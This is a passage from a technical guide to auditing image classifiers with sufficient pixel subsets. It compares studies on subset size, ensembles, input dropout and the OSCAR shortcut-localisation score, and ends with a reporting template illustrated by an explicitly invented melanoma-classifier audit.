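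Human accuracy needs an interval, because these tests are usually small. If people name $\hat p$ of $N$ subsets correctly, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 19 correct answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 12.5% to 27.8%. Guessing among ten labels would give 10%, so this reader did better than chance but still failed on most of the subsets.

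The formula assumes independent answers. If four people each label the same 100 pictures, treating their 400 answers as independent would narrow the interval to about 16% to 23%. That is too narrow because a picture that is hard for one person is usually hard for the others. An auditor can get a more realistic interval by resampling people and pictures separately.

The report should also name the network used to select the pixels. Carter and colleagues say in a footnote that their volunteers saw pixel subsets from earlier versions of the three CIFAR-10 networks, written in different software. They found that the earlier versions behaved similarly, but the human and network accuracies they compare come from different subsets.

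### Subset size as a sign of errors

Carter and colleagues treat small subsets as a bad sign, because their CIFAR-10 networks had smaller subsets for wrong predictions than for correct ones, even though the networks were less confident in the wrong predictions. They found the same on a sample of 2,000 artificially corrupted pictures, and suggest that small subsets may cause poor generalisation.

The mix of classes might partly explain why wrong predictions have smaller subsets. Subset size varies by class, so if a network's errors fall mostly in classes that need few pixels, its wrong predictions will have smaller subsets even if right and wrong predictions don't differ within any class. Comparing right and wrong predictions of the same label would remove this effect.

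Two other groups found the opposite. The table gives average subset sizes as percentages of the picture, with the MNIST figures converted from pixel counts.

| Study | Network | Pictures | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Inception v3 | ImageNet | 23.1 | 27.1 |
| Kelly and colleagues | ResNet152-D | ImageNet | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Kelly and colleagues | ConvNeXt-V2 Large | ImageNet | 7.5 | 12.2 |
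| Kelly and colleagues | EVA Giant | ImageNet | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Small fully connected network | MNIST | 22.6 | 50.9 |

Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets of the picture for errors than for correct classifications in all 15 of their networks. Each network made between 50 and 100 errors on the 500 labelled pictures. A subset only has to keep the original label ranked first. A wrong label often has a narrow lead, so losing a little of the evidence may change the label, and the search has to keep more of the picture.

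Wu and colleagues use another test, in which a verifier has to prove that no change of up to 5% in the removed pixels can alter the label. If a picture is close to the boundary between two labels, tiny changes can push it across, so most of its pixels have to stay fixed. Their score therefore measures how fragile a prediction is, while a SIS subset shows how few pixels are enough to produce the prediction on a grey background. A wrong prediction can be fragile and have a very small SIS subset.

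Wu and colleagues used the fragility score to detect errors. They took 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions, trained a simple classifier on subset size and confidence, and tested it on 300 of the 1,000. The classifier identified 82% correctly on MNIST and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. Subset size alone did about as well as confidence alone. Size did better than confidence at recognising pictures of the wrong kind. Given a digit and a converted photograph, it ranked the photograph as more foreign 93% of the time for CIFAR-10 pictures and 98% for traffic signs.

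These results on very small networks are encouraging, but half the predictions in the error test were wrong, while the MNIST network in the table is wrong on about 6% of ordinary test pictures. At that 6% rate, if the detector were 82% accurate on both right and wrong predictions, only about 23% of the predictions it flagged would be errors.

Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, counted separate sufficient subsets instead of measuring one. Their search divides a picture into 16 patches that follow its edges and removes the patch whose removal changes the confidence least. It repeats this on what is left until the next removal would change the label, then sets that subset aside and searches the rest of the picture. For a ResNet-101 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, accuracy was 53.8% where the search found one subset,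 80.8% where it found two, and 93.7% where it found ten or more.

Ten subsets that share no pixels cover at most 10% of the picture on average, so the most accurate group in this study had small subsets. This fits the results of Kelly and colleagues better than those of Carter and colleagues. The number of subsets also has a weakness as an audit score, because a source tag printed in two corners of a photograph would count as two subsets and make the prediction look better supported.

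### Why larger subsets are not always better

Carter and colleagues base their link between subset size and meaning on a human test that used only three sizes, all taken from the same removal orders. Human accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra 1% of the picture shown, between 5% and 30%. Temperature scaling enlarged a ResNet18's subsets by about 1% of the picture, and at that rate people would correctly identify less than one more picture in a hundred.

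The extra pixels may also be meaningless. A subset can be large because the search ranked the pixels badly or because the shortcut itself is large. A clear sky covers more pixels than a ruler, for example, but a ruler is just as much a shortcut.

The subset sizes of two networks are also hard to compare, because a confidence of 0.99 can reflect different amounts of evidence in each. Carter and colleagues decline to rank their networks for this reason. VGG16 had the smallest average subset before temperature scaling and the largest after it, even though scaling changed none of its labels. Scaling left only 23 pictures to average.

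Using the top label instead of a confidence threshold avoids that problem. But a network may have small subsets only because it copes well with masked pictures, and Kelly and colleagues suggest using subset size to measure this. In their results, the more accurate networks generally had smaller subsets. EVA Giant classified 89.4% of the labelled pictures correctly, while Inception v3, whose subsets were more than four times as large, classified 80.0% correctly. They also suggest that the large models' small subsets may indicate overfitting, and the sizes don't show which explanation is right.

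### Ensembles and input dropout

Carter and colleagues recommend two remedies for high-stakes uses, ensembles and input dropout, and judge both partly by whether they make subsets larger.

Their ensembles average the scores of several networks before converting them to probabilities. Five ResNet18s together correctly labelled 96.07% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.17% for a single network. On the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble labelled 77.00% correctly and the single network 75.08%.

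Ensembles may have larger sufficient subsets than single networks only because they average their members' scores. With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 needs a gap of 4.6 between the scores. Suppose a subset gives one network a gap of 6 and each of the other four a gap of 1. The subset is sufficient for the first network, but the average gap is 2, which gives the ensemble a confidence of 0.881. The search has to keep more pixels until enough members have large gaps to bring the average to 4.6. If all five networks had learned the same source tag, the tag would still be sufficient for the ensemble, which would be no safer than one network.

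Carter and colleagues applied input dropout during both training and testing, keeping each pixel with a probability of 0.8 and setting the others to zero. With dropout, subset sizes rose. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with dropout on the ordinary test set, the 2,000 newly collected pictures of CIFAR-10.1, and CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
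| ResNet20 | 92.52 → 91.02 | 83.98 → 81.88 | 69.44 → 75.46 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 → 94.15 | 88.89 → 86.28 | 75.08 → 80.35 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 → 91.09 | 86.23 → 81.00 | 74.14 → 80.43 |

Accuracy rose by five or six points on the corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C, which Carter and colleagues attribute to dropout disrupting the spurious signals. But it fell by two to five points on the new photographs, where a network that had stopped relying on quirks of the benchmark should, if anything, have done better. A simpler explanation for the gain is that blanked pixels resemble some of the corruptions, such as random noise, so training with dropout prepared the networks for them.

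Dropout may also enlarge the subsets directly. If it stays on during the search, all 25 pixels of a 25-pixel subset survive in only about one run in 265, so a reliable subset needs extra pixels. Researchers could test whether either remedy reduces reliance on shortcuts by applying it to networks with a planted watermark and measuring how often adding the watermark to new pictures still changes the answer.

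### Comparing regions across models

People can't recognise some cues. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, but clinicians generally can't name the features that reveal it. If a disease is more common in one sex in the training data, a diagnostic network may use those features as a shortcut, and nobody would recognise them in a subset.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for this case called OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). It compares three networks: the one under audit, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex.

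1. Make a heatmap for every test picture with each of the three networks.
2. Divide the pictures into the same regions, and rank the regions in each heatmap from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of every region across the test pictures, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how closely the audited network's ranking follows the attribute network's, after removing what the baseline's ranking explains.

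The last step uses a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$ is the correlation between the audited network and the attribute network, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are their correlations with the baseline, then

$$r_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\, r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

If $r_{TA}$ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.5, the result is 0.73, so the audited network and the attribute network favour the same regions well beyond what the task explains. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.25, the result is 0, because their shared resemblance to the baseline accounts for all of the correlation between them.

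Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three datasets. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, they paired blond hair with women. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they paired fluid around the lungs with one sex. For both, they trained the audited networks on 10,000 images, only 50 of which broke the pairing, and tested them on 1,000. In ADNI, a set of brain scans, they paired Alzheimer's disease with one sex, using 1,347 training scans and 502 test subjects.

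| Collection | Network | Partial correlation | Accuracy in predicting sex or gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet50 | 0.96 | 98.0 |
| CelebA | Inception v3 | 0.85 | 97.8 |
| CheXpert | ResNet50 | 0.91 | 92.4 |
| CheXpert | Inception v3 | 0.79 | 88.6 |
| ADNI | ResNet50 (3D) | 0.89 | 79.3 |

The regions in the first four rows are blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, and those in the last row come from an anatomical brain atlas. When the researchers added training pictures that broke the pairing, the correlation fell. With 40% of such pictures, it was near zero on CheXpert and negative on CelebA. The score therefore follows the strength of the shortcut, unlike several of the heatmap tests described earlier.

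A common alternative is to test whether an attribute can be predicted from a network's internal activity. On CelebA, a simple classifier given a ResNet50's internal activity ranked men and women correctly 98.2% of the time when the ResNet50 was trained on data with the shortcut, and 97.2% when it was trained on balanced data. These results were too close to show which network relied on gender.

Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that their map linked to gender and increased the influence of those linked to the task. This raised the CelebA ResNet50's accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the map, that accuracy averaged only 21.1%, which is good evidence that the regions mattered to the network's answers. On CheXpert, where the cue seems to be spread over the whole picture, the same method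 raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% and lowered Inception v3's from 34.6% to 33.4%.

OSCAR works even if no one can see the cue, but the auditor must already suspect an attribute and have labels for it. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a region shows the same part of the face or chest in every image. The score compares only locations, so it does not distinguish between networks that use the same region for different reasons.

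The significance test also makes the result look more certain than it is. It shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often chance produces as strong a correlation, which treats the regions as independent. But neighbouring regions have similar values, because a 224 × 224 picture has 196 regions and the heatmaps come from the last layer of a ResNet50, which has only 49 positions. The second check, which resamples the test pictures, does not have this problem.

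An auditor could apply the same comparison to sufficient subsets by counting how often each region appears in each network's subsets and ranking the regions by that count. Any search bias towards edges would affect all three networks, so comparing against the baseline would remove part of it.

### Pictures that the audit leaves out

Inception v3 labelled only 23,080 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with a confidence of at least 0.9, so the search could not run on the other 54%. The average subset size of 9.14% therefore applies only to these high-confidence pictures. On average, about 23 of the 50 validation pictures in each class qualified, and the averages for some classes may be based on far fewer.

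Leaving out more than half the pictures makes estimates for the whole data set very uncertain. If an auditor found that 70% of the 23,080 subsets lie mostly on the background, the share among all 50,000 pictures could be anywhere from 32% (if none of the excluded pictures had such a subset) to 86% (if all of them did). A threshold set at 90% of each picture's original confidence would include every picture, but a subset could then pass with low confidence, so it makes sense to report results for both thresholds.

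Wu and colleagues excluded pictures from the average for the opposite reason, because even an empty subset of pixels would have passed their test. For a network trained to resist adversarial examples, this removed 52.3% of the correctly labelled pictures. The reported average was 128 pixels, but counting the excluded pictures as zero would reduce it to about 61.

### A reporting template

The table lists what an audit report should contain, with entries for an invented audit of a melanoma classifier. All intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.

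| Item | What to report | Invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Design, version, input size, accuracy, calibration | ResNet50, version 3, 224 × 224 pixels; 88% accuracy; temperature 1.4 |
| Sampling | Source of the inputs and how the auditor chose them | 300 pictures, drawn at random from test pictures labelled "melanoma" by the classifier |
| Exclusions | Number left out at each step, and why | 114 of 300 below τ; 186 searched |
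| Search | Method, batch size, tie-breaking, subsets per input | Batched Gradient SIS, 50 pixels at a time, random tie-breaking, one subset each |
| Replacement | Value used, others tried, output on a blank input | Average colour, then blur; a grey picture gets 0.04 for "melanoma" |
| Threshold | τ, other values tried, when the auditor chose them | 0.9, and also 0.8; both fixed before the search |
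| Seeds | Repeats of the search and of training | Three searches per picture; three copies of the network |
| Baselines | Results for random features | The same number of random pixels reached τ in 1 of 186 pictures |
| Controls | Other-class search, edits to the cue, unrelated edits | "Melanoma" search on 80 "benign" pictures without rulers: 9 reached τ. Ruler added to 100 such pictures: 44 became "melanoma" (35–54%). Blank strip added: 5 did (2–11%). |
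| Per-class results | Scores for every label, or a reason for leaving one out | "Benign" not searched, because a grey picture already gets 0.96 for it |
| Scores | Size, location and human accuracy, with spread or intervals | Median size 3.1%. In 62 of 186 pictures (27–40%), at least half the subset lay on a ruler. Two dermatologists both named the ruler in 51 of the 62. |
| Claims | Which of the four claims the auditor makes, and for which inputs | Sufficient: yes, for the 186. Meaningless to people: no. Predicts the label: yes, since 41% of melanomas and 12% of benign growths in the training data have rulers. Produced the decision: yes, for some pictures. |

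The last entry needs one more test. Of the 186 pictures, 80 had a ruler. When the auditor painted out the ruler, the label changed to "benign" in 31 of them (29–50%), compared with 3 (1–10%) after an unrelated edit of the same size. The auditor can conclude that the ruler was decisive in many of these pictures, but not that it was decisive in all 62 whose subsets lay mostly on a ruler. In the others, the growth alone may have been enough to keep the label unchanged. Because some pictures were excluded, the share of all 300 with a subset mostly on a ruler could be anywhere from 21% to 59%.

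Existing forms cover only part of this template. Carter and colleagues' paper includes a completed checklist from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which has items on code, training details, error bars, computing resources and the instructions given to human participants. An audit report should include these too. But the checklist has no entry for excluded inputs or replacement values, and its question about claims covers only whether the abstract and introduction state them accurately.

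Guidance for medical AI and model documentation focuses on the classifier's performance. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, includes reporting results with confidence intervals, including for important patient groups. Model cards, a common format for describing trained models, have sections for intended uses and results by group. An auditor could attach the completed template to either one, so that a hospital reading about the melanoma classifier's 88% accuracy would also learn that adding a ruler changed its classification of 44 of 100 benign pictures to melanoma.
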